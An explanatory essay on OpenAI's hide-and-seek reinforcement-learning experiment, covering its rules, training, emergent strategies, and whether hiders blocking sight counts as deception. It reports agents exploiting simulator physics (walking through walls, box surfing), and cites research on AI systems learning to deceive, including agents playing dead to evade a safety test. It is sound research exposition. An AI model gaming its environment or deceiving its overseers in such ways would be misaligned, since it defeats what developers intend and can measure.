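# Hiding strategies in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, and whether they count as deception

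## The game and how the agents were trained

In September 2019, OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which small teams of simulated agents learned hide-and-seek by playing against copies of themselves over hundreds of millions of games. The hiders scored when the seekers could not see them, and the seekers scored when they could. Although the score did not reward building anything, the hiders learned to drag boxes together into shelters and to put the ramps out of the seekers' reach, and the seekers learned ways around both defences. The paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020 and describes six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known its environment supported some of them.

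Baker and colleagues present the work as a study of tool use. The question of deception comes from related research. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of systems that have learned to mislead, holds that deception is especially likely to emerge when developers train a system to win games with a social element. Its examples include agents that learned to play dead to escape a safety test. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with language models playing the game Among Us, says deception can include hiding information, and traces deception to training in which agents see only part of their world and earn rewards that depend on others. Hide-and-seek has both features. It is harder to say whether stacking boxes in front of an opponent is deception in the way a bluff at poker is. The answer depends on what a seeker can observe, what a hider can do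 about it, and what the training rewarded.

### The rules

Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps and takes place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The arena holds one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes (at least three elongated, and so useful for building walls), two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms. The numbers of agents and boxes, the box shapes, the starting positions and the wall layout vary randomly between episodes, so a team cannot rely on memorising one good location.

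During the preparation phase, the first 40% of the episode (96 steps), the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. On each later step, every hider receives +1 if all of them are hidden from the seekers, and −1 if a seeker sees even one of them. Each seeker receives the opposite reward.

An agent's body is a sphere, and it has three kinds of action, which it can combine on the same step:

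- *Move*: push itself along either horizontal axis, or turn.
- *Grab*: bind itself to the closest object for as long as the action stays on.
- *Lock*: fix an object in place.

Agents can grab and lock only objects that are in front of them and within a small radius. They have no actions for jumping, climbing or sending messages. To get over a wall, an agent has to move up a ramp.

Agents on both teams can lock objects, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. This rule affects much of the game, because a hider that locks a ramp during the preparation phase can keep the seekers from using it for the rest of the episode. Teammates share locks, and when Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own lock instead, training needed drastically more play.

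The last rule gives an agent a penalty of 10 for leaving an 18-metre square, ten times what it can lose on a single step by being in view. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the rule's origin in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of machine-learning systems surprising their makers. In early builds the plane was endless. The hiders learned to use their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They always won, which left the seekers with nothing to learn. The researchers responded by enclosing the space and adding the penalty.

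Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena, the *quadrant* environment, which they use for illustration. It has one room in a corner, with one or two doors whose positions change between episodes. Two boxes start inside the room, a single ramp starts inside or outside it, and the seekers always start outside. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp, so hiders can't keep the ramp from the seekers by locking it.

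Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, from November 2019, draws on interviews with the researchers and is mostly reliable, but its rules differ slightly from those in the paper. It describes walls that agents could push around, lets only the hiders lock objects, and has the seekers lose a point if they have found nobody "by the end of the round". In the paper, the walls are fixed, either team can lock objects, and scoring is continuous through the main phase. The scoring difference matters most, because it means a hider can be seen for a few steps and still do well over the episode.

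### What an agent observes

The 2019 agents receive lists of numbers giving the position and velocity of each object and each other agent, plus the sizes of the boxes, so they do not have to identify a box from an image. *AgentGarten* (2026) restages a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. Its agents run on a pretrained model and receive only rendered first-person images.

An agent receives an entry for something only if that thing is in its line of sight, with nothing opaque in between, and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. The program masks out all other entries. A seeker with its back to a hider therefore gets no entry for that hider, even if the hider is in the open.

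Each agent also has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body, which work roughly like the lidar on a self-driving car. These cover the directions that the cone leaves out. Presumably a seeker's sensors could detect a hider standing behind it as an obstacle at a certain distance, but couldn't distinguish the hider from a box.

Each agent also receives information on which team it and the others belong to, and on how much time is left in the preparation phase. Its network has a memory layer whose contents carry over from one step to the next, so an object that a seeker observed at step 100 can still affect what it does at step 130, after the object has dropped out of view. This memory matters to the question of deception because without it a seeker could not keep a record of where a hider went.

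### How the agents learned

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns points for getting a mug into the sink and loses them for breaking it. Nobody shows the robot the right movements, but over many attempts it repeats the movements that led to points more often. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, a rule that uses what the agent observes to assign a probability to each available action. In the hide-and-seek experiment, the policy is a neural network whose choices are close to random at the start.

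It is hard to work out which actions led to a reward. Suppose a hider drags a box into a doorway at step 20. It receives no reward before the preparation phase ends, 76 steps later, and by then it has done dozens of other things. Baker and colleagues therefore trained a second network alongside the first. This *value network* (the paper also calls it a critic) predicts how much reward an agent will collect from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for slightly less. It does not choose actions.

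At each step, the training method compares the value network's earlier prediction with the reward received plus the network's new prediction. If the second figure is higher, the game is going better than predicted, and the actions just before that step get credit. At the paper's settings, the difference counts for about 5% less with each step separating it from an action, so an action taken 50 steps earlier gets only about 7% of the full credit. The hider at step 20 therefore learns very little directly from the seekers' later failure to get in. It learns because the value network, after enough games, predicts a better outcome as soon as the box is in the doorway.

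Training updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of play with the current policy and adjusting the policy in small steps over several passes through that batch. The adjustments raise the probability of actions that went better than predicted and lower that of the others. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction (20% in hide-and-seek), PPO stops rewarding further movement, which keeps one lucky batch from ruining a working policy.

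The training methods were not new in 2019, and Baker and colleagues stress that they used standard algorithms at large scale. The training buffer held 320,000 fragments of play, each ten steps long, and the system discarded each fragment after at most four rounds of updates. The network was small, with 1.6 million parameters.

The value network receives the full state of the arena, including the agents and objects that are hidden from the policy. This split was used earlier in robotics. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), which Baker and colleagues cite, gave the policy camera images and gave the value network, or critic, the simulator's exact record of the scene, which significantly improved performance. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) applies a refined version to simulated drones that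 chase by camera, giving the critic the policy's memory as well as the full state.

When a seeker starts around a wall with a hider behind it, the value network's prediction can rise before the seeker sees the hider, because the network receives the hider's position as an input. The decision to go around the wall therefore gets credit early. The policy can learn from this only to the extent that its own observations or memory give some clue about where hiders tend to be. The value network isn't used after training, so the finished agents act only on what they observe and remember. Training did rely on information about hidden objects, though, and agents trained without it made less progress.

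The agents trained through *self-play*, meaning that they played against copies of themselves. Hiders and seekers all used the same policy network, with the same parameters, and the team information in an agent's input determined which role it played. Each agent acted separately, using its own observations and memory.

Self-play is useful because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. A known weakness is that a policy trained only against its latest version can forget how to beat older ones, so old tricks start working again. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) note in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that successful self-play systems generally guard against this by mixing in a wide range of past opponents. Baker and colleagues did this modestly, giving each player a 5% chance in each episode of using a policy drawn at random from earlier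 in training.

### Autocurricula

The word "autocurricula" in the title of the hide-and-seek paper comes from the same essay, which Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind published in March 2019, six months before the OpenAI experiment. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges so that each prepares the learner for the next. In an *autocurriculum*, the series arises without anyone arranging it, as several learners adapt to one another and each improvement by one changes the problem the others have to solve.

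They illustrate this with the board game Go. Someone playing alone, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones, would soon find that the best plan is to line the edge, and would then have nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied people for thousands of years.

Leibo and colleagues propose autocurricula as a way around a practical bottleneck: agents get no cleverer than their environments require, and building new environments by hand is slow. They also use the idea to explain how learners discover new behaviour. An agent is usually thought to face a trade-off between doing what already works and trying something else. In an autocurriculum, it can keep pursuing reward, and its opponent's progress will push it into unfamiliar situations by making the old behaviour less rewarding. In hide-and-seek, a ramp is of little use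 to a seeker while the hiders are running about in the open. It becomes valuable once the hiders learn to wall themselves in, even though the rules and the reward haven't changed. Baker and colleagues call strategies that appear in this way, without being directly rewarded, *emergent*.

Leibo and colleagues warn that an autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies without making progress, as in rock-paper-scissors, where players can answer each move with one they have already tried. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers could use ramps to get into the shelters, the hiders could go back to running, the seekers could forget how to use ramps, and the hiders could then return to building shelters.

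## The six stages: shelters, locked ramps and the seekers' answers

In OpenAI's published training runs, the teams went through six stages over nearly half a billion games, rather than getting stuck in such a cycle. From the second stage on, each began when one team found a way to counter the other's strategy.

| Stage | Team that learns it | Approximate episodes since training began |
|---|---|---|
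| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Shelter building | Hiders | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking the spare boxes | Hiders | 458 million |

The last figure comes only from Quanta Magazine, which also puts box surfing a little later, at almost 390 million. The others are rough figures from Baker and colleagues, who also report that their default model needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, about 20% more than the 110 million in the table. The two numbers may mark different moments, since agents take up a strategy gradually and deciding when a stage has begun takes judgement.

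Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Thor Benson of the news site Inverse (2019) that the games took five days of real time, with around 4,000 running in parallel. The article's subtitle wrongly gives 4,000 as the total. If the pace was steady, that is about four million games an hour. At that rate, the hiders needed two or three hours to counter the ramps, and the seekers needed nearly three days to get around that defence.

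### Running, chasing and the first shelters

Early in training, the agents move more or less at random, sometimes backwards. Hiders that happen to move away from the seekers collect more reward, so hiders learn to run away, and seekers learn to chase them. Neither team deliberately uses the boxes or ramps yet.

Running works to some extent because the hiders have a head start of 96 steps and the arena has fixed walls to get behind. But a hider that relies on running must keep something opaque between itself and every seeker on every step, while the seekers are moving too. A wall that blocks one seeker's view may not block the view of another coming from the side. If even one hider is visible, the reward turns negative for the whole team.

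After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start to use the boxes. During the preparation phase, a hider drags a box against a wall or another box and locks it. The hiders repeat this until boxes and walls enclose them. Without the lock, a seeker could pull a box out of the way.

Once the hiders finish a shelter, chasing is useless because the seekers have no line of sight to anyone inside. The hiders can sit still for the remaining 144 steps and collect +1 on each. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts.

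The shelters are open at the top. Agents can push themselves only horizontally, so they have no obvious way to lift a box to make a roof. A seeker that gets high enough can see in or drop in.

### Ramps, and the defence against them

The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to use ramps to get into the shelter. A seeker pushes a ramp against the shelter, goes round to the low end, and climbs up and over the wall. Once inside, it can see the hiders, and the boxes around them block their escape.

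The seekers needed three times as long to learn to use ramps as the hiders had needed to learn to build shelters. This is not surprising, because a partly built shelter still earns the hiders some reward, since two well-placed boxes will block some lines of sight some of the time. A seeker that has pushed a ramp halfway to a shelter gets no reward for it and keeps losing a point per step. Presumably some seekers had to get over a wall by luck before the value network could learn that a ramp beside a shelter made reward more likely.

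The hiders responded within about 10 million episodes. Before or while building their shelter, they dragged the ramps to the outer edge of the arena, far from the shelter, and locked them there. When the preparation phase ended, the seekers could neither move nor unlock the ramps, so they couldn't climb the shelter walls. The hiders probably learned this quickly because they already knew how to grab, drag and lock boxes, and only had to do the same with ramps.

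The defence takes time. The arena has two ramps, and a seeker needs only one loose ramp, so the hiders have to secure both and still finish the shelter within 96 steps.

Quanta Magazine reports that none of the first four stages had surprised the researchers, who suspected that the agents had run out of new things to learn. The ramp looked like the seekers' only way over a wall, and the hiders had taken it away before the seekers could move. No further stage appeared for the next 270 million episodes, more than twice as many as the first four stages had taken altogether.

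However, a lock only stops an object from moving. A seeker can still climb a ramp that the hiders have locked at the edge of the arena, but it leads nowhere useful unless the seeker brings something to the top.

### Box surfing

The seekers eventually learned to ride a box to the hiders' shelter. A seeker finds a box that the hiders have left loose and drags it to one of the locked ramps, which it needs because the boxes are too high to get onto from the ground. It moves up the ramp and onto the box, then grabs the box and moves, and the box slides along the floor with the seeker on top. At the shelter, the seeker looks or drops in.

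A seeker on a box is as high as a ramp would have taken it, and it can move anywhere in the arena at that height. It may not need to enter the shelter, because its reward depends on seeing a hider and it can see over the walls from the box.

This would not work in the real world. When someone stands on a crate and pulls on its edge, their feet push the crate the opposite way. These forces cancel out, so the person and the crate stay where they are unless something outside them supplies a force, as the ground does when a person walks.

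In hide-and-seek, an agent's move action applies a force directly to its body. OpenAI explained in a caption, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that this works "regardless of whether they are on the ground or not". When an agent is on a box, the force comes from outside both the agent and the box. Grabbing the box binds the two together, so the force moves both if it is strong enough to overcome the friction under the box.

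Nobody on the team had thought of this. "We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Baker told Benson. The belief that ramp defence was final had depended on the assumption that an agent on top of a box could not move it, but the simulator had never enforced this. From the first game, seekers could have climbed a ramp onto a box and ridden it, but they had no reason to while they could push a ramp straight up to the shelter.

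The number of actions involved also helps explain the long wait. The seeker has to choose a loose box, take it away from the hiders to the edge of the arena, leave it close enough to the ramp, climb the ramp, get across onto the box, grab it and steer. It gains nothing until the end of this sequence, and the first part seems counterproductive because it takes the seeker away from the hiders it is supposed to find. The seeker also has only 144 time steps to do all this. If it reaches the shelter at step 200, it has already lost 104 points and can win back at most 40.

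### Locking the spare boxes

The hiders responded at around 458 million episodes by locking the boxes before building the shelter, so that no seeker could take one to a ramp. More precisely, they lock every object that they are not using for the shelter, according to the World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), a republished TechCrunch report. Some accounts say they lock every box first, which can't be quite right, because they need boxes they can still move to build the shelter.

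Once the hiders have locked all the ramps and spare boxes, a seeker can still climb a ramp and cross onto any box next to it, but the box won't move. The seekers have no known answer to this. The researchers reported no seventh stage, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because training ended at a little under 500 million games, perhaps 40 million after the hiders began to lock the spare boxes, and the researchers had already been wrong once about which stage was last.

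The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the spare boxes. It had risen when they learned to build shelters and again when they learned ramp defence.

The likely reason is lack of time. An arena can hold up to nine boxes as well as the two ramps, and a hider can lock an object only when it is right in front of it. The hiders therefore have to visit each object in the same 96 steps they have for building a shelter. In an arena with three boxes, all of which go into the shelter, this adds no work, but a lone hider in an arena with nine boxes may be unable to finish. The defence also has to be nearly complete to help much, because a seeker needs only one loose box to surf on.

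The seekers were also still improving. At 380 million episodes they had only just begun to surf, and with practice they would have become faster and more reliable at it in every game where the hiders missed a box. The reward is averaged over all these games, and because one team's gain is the other's loss, it measures only how each team does against the other. The hiders' score could therefore fall because the seekers were improving faster, even if the hiders were playing better than ever and better than they would have without the new defence.

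### How the researchers identified the stages

For the same reason, the researchers could not tell from the reward which stage the agents had reached. OpenAI notes that in a game between learners, a flat reward curve may mean that both teams have stopped improving or that both are improving at the same rate. Chess-style ratings can show that later agents beat earlier ones, but not whether they win with a new strategy or a better version of an old one.

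Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many of each they locked, both during the preparation phase and over the whole episode. The preparation-phase measurements reflect only the hiders' actions, because the seekers can't move then.

Each stage changes these measurements differently. When the hiders start building shelters, they move and lock more boxes during the preparation phase. When the seekers learn to use ramps, ramp movement rises in the main phase. The hiders then defend against this by moving and locking the ramps before the seekers are free. When surfing, the seekers move boxes late in the episode, after the hiders have normally finished building. In the last defence, the hiders lock even more boxes early on.

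These statistics have limits, as OpenAI acknowledges. They measure how far a ramp moves but not in which direction, so a seeker pushing a ramp towards a shelter would produce the same figure as one pushing it away. In the main phase, it is also unclear which team moved an object. Someone still has to watch the games to know that a rise in box movement means surfing. The statistics are more useful for finding when a behaviour the researchers already recognised became common, and would be a poor way to discover one nobody had noticed.

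### Division of labour

According to the World Economic Forum report, two hiders often did not have time to go after the ramps together, so one prepared the shelter while the other dealt with the ramps.

The object statistics are consistent with this. According to Baker and colleagues, teams of two hiders lock 25% more boxes than a hider playing alone, and teams of three lock 36% more. The increases are not proportional to team size because the number of boxes stays the same. A lone hider already locks a good share of them, so larger teams soon run out of boxes to lock.

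More locked boxes do not by themselves prove that the hiders specialise, because two hiders that each did a bit of everything and ignored each other would also lock more boxes than a single hider. The evidence for separate roles comes mainly from watching the games. A count of how often hiders split up would be more informative than a description of typical play.

The hiders could still split the work, even though the agents can't send messages and all run on the same network. Hiders in different places receive different observations. If one starts beside a ramp and another beside a pile of boxes, a single policy such as "deal with whatever is closest, unless a teammate is already there" would send them to different jobs. The shared reward encourages this because a hider gains nothing from being well hidden if its teammate is in the open. It therefore has as much reason to secure a ramp that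 threatens the other hider as one that threatens itself. Because teammates can undo each other's locks, a hider that comes back late from the edge of the arena can unlock a box to get into the shelter.

### The fixed-room version

The same contest is easier to follow in the quadrant environment, where the hiders only have to close the doors of the corner room instead of designing a shelter.

The hiders begin by pushing the boxes into the doorways and locking them so that the seekers can't enter, which Dharna and colleagues describe as wedging blocks into chokepoints. The seekers then learn to place the ramp against the outside of the room and go over the wall.

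In the main game, the hiders would lock the ramp far away. In this version they can't lock it, and a seeker could fetch it from anywhere in the arena, so they bring it into the room. If the ramp starts outside, a hider leaves during the preparation phase and pulls it in before the hiders close the doors.

The hiders need to fetch the ramp before they close the doors. If they close the doors first, the ramp is left outside, where the seekers have learned to use it to get in. Fetching the ramp seems to achieve nothing at the time, since it uses up steps and leaves a door open to prevent something the seekers would do dozens of steps later. The hiders can learn to do it only because they have played many games against seekers that use ramps.

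Taking the ramp inside is a stronger defence than locking it at the edge. A seeker needs a ramp to get onto a box, so if the only ramp is inside the room, seekers can't surf either. Quanta Magazine shows that hiders in the main game sometimes keep ramps inside their shelters instead of locking them. But the main game has two ramps, and the hiders have to build a shelter around them, so dragging a ramp to the edge is presumably easier.

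### Exploits of the simulator

The agents found several other tricks, outside the six stages, that the researchers had not intended. In the best known, hiders carried a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely, which led the researchers to add a penalty for leaving the play area. To see past the wall, a seeker would have to draw level with the hider, and the hiders' head start makes that very difficult on a plane with no edge.

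Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's announcement and on Jeff Clune, one of their co-authors, write that the hiders would always win this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised the announcement when it came out, says that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box "in rare cases". Both could be true if the hiders discovered the trick in only a few training runs but always won with it in those runs. Packt Hub is probably more reliable on how often it happened, since it follows OpenAI's description more closely.

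The hiders also found a way to get rid of ramps. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, it went through the wall and ended up outside, where the seekers could not reach it. OpenAI described this as abuse of the simulator's contact physics, the rules that stop solid objects from passing through one another. Simulators of this kind calculate motion in small time steps and push objects apart when they start to overlap. If an agent jams an object hard into a corner, the object can overlap two walls at once, and the correction may push it out on the wrong side, though OpenAI did not explain the exact mechanism.

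Removing the ramps is better for the hiders than locking them, because a ramp outside the walls can't help a seeker climb onto a box. A team that could reliably remove both ramps would have no need to lock the spare boxes. The hiders in the published runs later learned to lock boxes, which suggests that they could not remove the ramps reliably, perhaps because the angle had to be so precise.

The seekers had no jumping action, but Packt Hub reports that a seeker could launch itself upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Surfing also let seekers gain height, and it didn't require a ramp beside the shelter.

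It is debatable whether box surfing belongs with these exploits or with the strategies. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, and it does depend on a force that no real body could exert on itself. Baker and colleagues, however, count it as a stage. Its effect on the game may be a better guide than its physics. Endless running left the seekers with nothing to learn, and the researchers changed the rules to stop it. Surfing was just as unrealistic, but the hiders could counter it under the existing rules and learned to do so within about 80 million episodes.

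## What being hidden means in this game

All six stages came out of one short scoring rule. Apart from the penalty for leaving the play area, a hider's reward at step *t* of an episode is:

- *r*(*t*) = 0 during the preparation phase (steps 1 to 96)
- *r*(*t*) = +1 on a later step if no seeker sees any hider
- *r*(*t*) = −1 on a later step if at least one seeker sees at least one hider

A seeker receives −*r*(*t*). Over the 144 scored steps, each hider earns 144 − 2*S*, where *S* is the number of those steps on which any seeker saw any hider.

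If a shelter holds for the whole episode, *S* is zero and each hider earns +144. If a seeker gets in after 60 scored steps and keeps a hider in view from then on, each hider gains 60 points and loses 84, finishing on −24, while each seeker finishes on +24. A shelter that fails permanently has to last more than 72 scored steps for the hiders to finish with a positive score.

These totals are undiscounted. In training, Baker and colleagues discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, which changes the totals to about +125 and −12, counting from the first scored step. The failed shelter's total becomes slightly less negative because its losses come late.

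Seekers never catch anyone, and the game continues when they find a hider. If a hider is in view for ten steps, its team scores 20 points less than if the hider had stayed out of sight, whether one seeker sees it or three do.

The hiders receive the same penalty whether one of them is visible or three are. Suppose, for illustration, that each hider picked its own spot and stayed out of view 90% of the time, independently of the others. A lone hider would average a reward of +0.8 per step. Three hiders would average about +0.46, because all of them would be out of view together only 73% of the time, and six would average barely more than zero. Hiders that share a closed shelter largely avoid this problem, because the same walls protect all of them. When Baker and colleagues tested trained agents in teams of four to six hiders, larger than any in training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually.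 We would expect this if the hiders mostly shelter together, but it doesn't prove that they do.

The reward has no term for what a seeker believes. If every agent and object is in the same place at every step of two episodes, the hiders get the same reward in both, even if the seekers' memories hold a perfect record of the hiders' positions in one episode and nothing in the other.

A seeker's information still matters indirectly, because it affects where the seeker goes. If a seeker spends 30 steps searching the wrong end of the arena when it could have had a hider in view, the hiders gain 30 points instead of losing 30. Misleading the seekers could therefore raise the hiders' score. But hiders inside a shelter that holds already get the maximum score of +144, so they would gain nothing more if the seekers were also wrong about their location. Any incentive to mislead would be stronger early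 in training, when the hiders only run, and in games where they fail to finish the shelter.

### What counts as seeing

The published descriptions do not specify exactly when a seeker "sees" a hider. A seeker receives data about a hider only when the hider is in its line of sight and inside its 135-degree cone of vision, but the reward might depend on both conditions or only on line of sight.

OpenAI's descriptions of the game do not settle whether a hider behind a seeker's back counts as hidden. Baker and colleagues write that hiders must avoid the seekers' line of sight, and their description of the agents' observations lists line of sight and the vision cone as separate conditions. Taken literally, this means the cone does not affect the reward. But they also write that seekers must keep "vision" of the hiders, which would be an odd way to describe a seeker with a hider behind its back.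 OpenAI's announcement uses the same wording. The README for *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, the code OpenAI released with the paper, names the file that sets up the game (hide_and_seek.py) but does not define "seen".

Whether the reward includes the vision cone matters in the open, because the cone covers 37.5% of the directions around an agent. If it does, a hider can score by staying behind the seekers, and a seeker can lose a point by turning away. If it doesn't, a seeker can earn a point for a hider that is missing from its list of visible agents, which would put the reward even further from what the seeker observes. The cone makes no difference for hiders in a closed shelter, because the seekers have no line of sight to them whichever way they face.

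It is also unclear whether the seekers can watch during the preparation phase. In the children's game, the seeker shuts their eyes and counts. Here the seekers cannot move, but neither Baker and colleagues nor OpenAI say that their vision is blocked. If they can see, a seeker with a clear view of the building site receives the positions of the hiders and boxes while the hiders build the shelter, and can remember some of this in the main phase.

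There is one small hint that seekers can observe during the preparation phase. Every agent's observations include the time left in that phase, which would be useless to a seeker that observed nothing until it ended. But both teams run on the same network, so the seekers might have this input only because the hiders need it, which leaves this point unsettled too.

### View, location and access

The word "hidden" can mean several things, and in this game they can come apart:

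- *Hidden from view*: no seeker has line of sight to the hider, whatever the seeker knows about where it is.
- *Unknown location*: the seeker does not know, and cannot infer, where the hider is.
- *Physical exclusion*: the seeker cannot get to a place from which it could see the hider.

The reward depends only on whether the seekers can see the hiders. It can help the hiders stay out of view if the seekers don't know where to look, but physically keeping the seekers out helps even when they do.

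A hider can also be hidden from view when its location is no secret and nothing blocks the seekers from reaching it. Some hiders ran off across the endless plane behind a box. A seeker only had to follow the box to know where they were, and nothing blocked it from going around to the far side. The hiders stayed out of view because they had a head start and kept moving.

Three thought experiments help show what each strategy relies on. Each is about how well the same strategy would do if one thing about the game changed, not what agents would learn by training under the new rules. Nobody has run them on the trained agents.

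- *Coordinates*: every seeker receives the exact position of every hider at every step. It still has to see a hider to score.
- *Glass*: boxes and walls are solid but transparent.
- *Curtains*: boxes and walls are opaque, but agents can walk through them.

A sound shelter, meaning one with no gaps and no ramp or loose box left for the seekers, passes the coordinates test. Even if the seekers know exactly where the hiders are and walk up to the boxes, they can't see in, so the hiders still earn +144.

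If the boxes were glass, the shelter would fail. The seekers would still be stuck outside, but they could see in, and the hiders lose a point on every step that a seeker sees them. If the sides were curtains, the shelter would work only until a seeker walked through one. The shelter depends on the actual boxes being both opaque and solid. Because they are opaque, a seeker can see the hiders only from inside or above, and because they are solid, it can't easily get to either place.

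Ducking behind a wall gives nearly the opposite results. It usually fails the coordinates test, because a seeker that knows which wall to go behind can walk round it. The hider may not get much warning, since the wall also blocks its view of the seeker. Ducking fails at once with glass walls, but it works nearly as well with curtains as with ordinary walls, because the seeker could already walk round and the curtains only give it a shorter route.

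The curtain version would be much closer to the children's game. Hiders would be safe only if the seekers didn't know which curtain to look behind, so an unlikely corner would be a better hiding place than a big cluster of boxes. In the actual game, the boxes are solid, so hiders don't need to keep their location secret.

One variant that Baker and colleagues trained comes fairly close to the coordinates test. They placed five food pellets near each other in a central area a quarter as wide as the room. After the preparation phase, each pellet could give the hiders an extra point per step, but only while a hider was close to it and the whole team was hidden. The seekers could observe the pellets too. The hiders therefore had a strong reason to be in a place the seekers could have predicted.

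The hiders built their shelters around the food anyway. The amount they ate rose as they learned to build, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned ramp defence. So the hiders could do well in a predictable place, and the seekers' ability to get over the walls was what limited them. Baker and colleagues did not measure whether the seekers used the food to predict where the hiders would be, so this is weaker evidence than a test that gave the seekers the hiders' coordinates.

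In another version, a single pellet disappeared when a hider came close and reappeared elsewhere in the central area. When that area was a fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to build a shelter large enough to cover all of it. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small shelter to protect themselves.

### Ramp defence

Hiders can defend against ramps without hiding anything. In the main game, they deny the seekers a means of access by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. The seekers can see exactly where both ramps are but cannot move either.

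Locking the ramps helps the hiders only if they also have a shelter. If they locked both ramps but stood in the open, they would lose a point on every step they were in view. If the shelter were made of glass boxes, locking the ramps would still keep the seekers from climbing in, but it would earn the hiders nothing because the seekers could see them. If it were made of curtains, locking the ramps would be pointless because the seekers could walk through.

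In the quadrant environment, keeping the ramp inside the room stops the seekers from using it. The ramp is also out of sight there, but that is a side effect. If the room had glass walls, the seekers could see the ramp but still couldn't use it. Locking the spare boxes likewise stops the seekers from using them.

### Walling in the seekers

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a game where the reward did not depend on visibility. Three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers in a walled arena with seven long boxes. Every time a seeker collected a pellet, each seeker gained 3 points and each hider lost 3. An episode lasted 200 steps, and only the hiders could move during the first 100. The hiders could not move during the last 60, so whatever they had built had to protect the food without their help.

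After about 70 billion samples of play, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, using two so that the seekers couldn't get out. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third hider quickly fetched a box, leaving the other two room to escape. Baker and colleagues write that this completely surprised them. They had expected the hiders to build a large shelter over as much of the food as possible, which never happened.

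Hiders received a penalty for staying too close to the wall after the preparation phase. Without it, the strategy appeared in half the time, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied for the whole episode, the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers with a long box, which took twice as long to learn.

The trap would still work if the seekers knew the coordinates of everything, because that knowledge would not get them out. It would also work if the boxes were glass, since the seekers could see all 50 pellets but not reach any. It would fail only if the boxes were replaced with curtains, which block sight but not movement. The hiders are keeping the seekers away from the food, whether or not anyone can see anyone.

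| Strategy | Coordinates | Glass | Curtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducking behind a wall | Usually fails | Fails | Works about as well as before |
| Sound shelter | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Ramp defence | Survives | Keeps seekers out but earns nothing | Pointless |
| Trapping the seekers (food-protection game) | Survives | Survives | Fails |

The hiders build the trap much as they build a shelter, using the preparation phase to drag long boxes into place and close off a space. The shelter keeps the seekers from seeing the hiders, while the trap keeps the seekers from eating. Building a closed barrier is therefore poor evidence that the agents have learned anything about concealment. They may have learned only that a closed barrier in a certain place leads to more reward.

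Trapping the seekers could also work in hide-and-seek, since opaque boxes around them would block their view of everyone outside. Baker and colleagues do not describe hiders doing this in the main game. Perhaps it was harder to learn there, because there were up to three seekers to trap and sometimes only one hider.

### Cover and concealment

A soldier behind a bush is hidden but not protected from bullets or shells. Armies have separate words for being hidden and being protected. The U.S. Army's glossary of military terms, *FM 1-02.1*, defines concealment as "protection from observation or surveillance" and cover as "protection from the effects of fires", meaning weapons fire.

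The distinction between cover and concealment is not always clear. The U.S. Army's *TC 3-21.75* (2013), a manual of basic combat skills, includes enemy observation among the things that cover protects against. A thick stone wall provides both cover and concealment, a bulletproof glass box would provide cover without much concealment, and a curtain would provide only concealment.

Nobody shoots in hide-and-seek, so the hiders don't need cover in the strict sense of protection from fire. The sides of a shelter physically stop seekers, and the Army glossary has closer terms for that. To "block" is to deny the enemy access to an area or a way into it, which fits ramp defence well. To "contain" is to stop, hold or surround an enemy force, as the hiders do in the food-protection game.

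A shelter counts as concealment under the Army's definition, even if the enemy knows where everyone is. But much of the 2013 manual's practical advice is about keeping the enemy from finding a position at all, because "if your position can be detected, it can be hit by enemy fire." Soldiers should avoid putting anything where the enemy expects it, break up familiar shapes and move as little as possible. They should also gather camouflage material from a wide area, because a patch stripped of vegetation may attract attention.

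The hiders follow almost none of this advice. Their shelter is a conspicuous cluster of boxes that they don't try to disguise. The seekers have nothing to fire at it, so the hiders lose nothing by being found as long as the walls hold. Training therefore gave them little reason to make a sound shelter harder to find.

The hiders could not have learned camouflage in the ordinary sense, such as passing for a box, because a seeker's observations list any hider it can see as an agent, whatever is around it. A hider can still get out of sight behind a box.

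## Whether blocking sight is deception if deception requires a false belief

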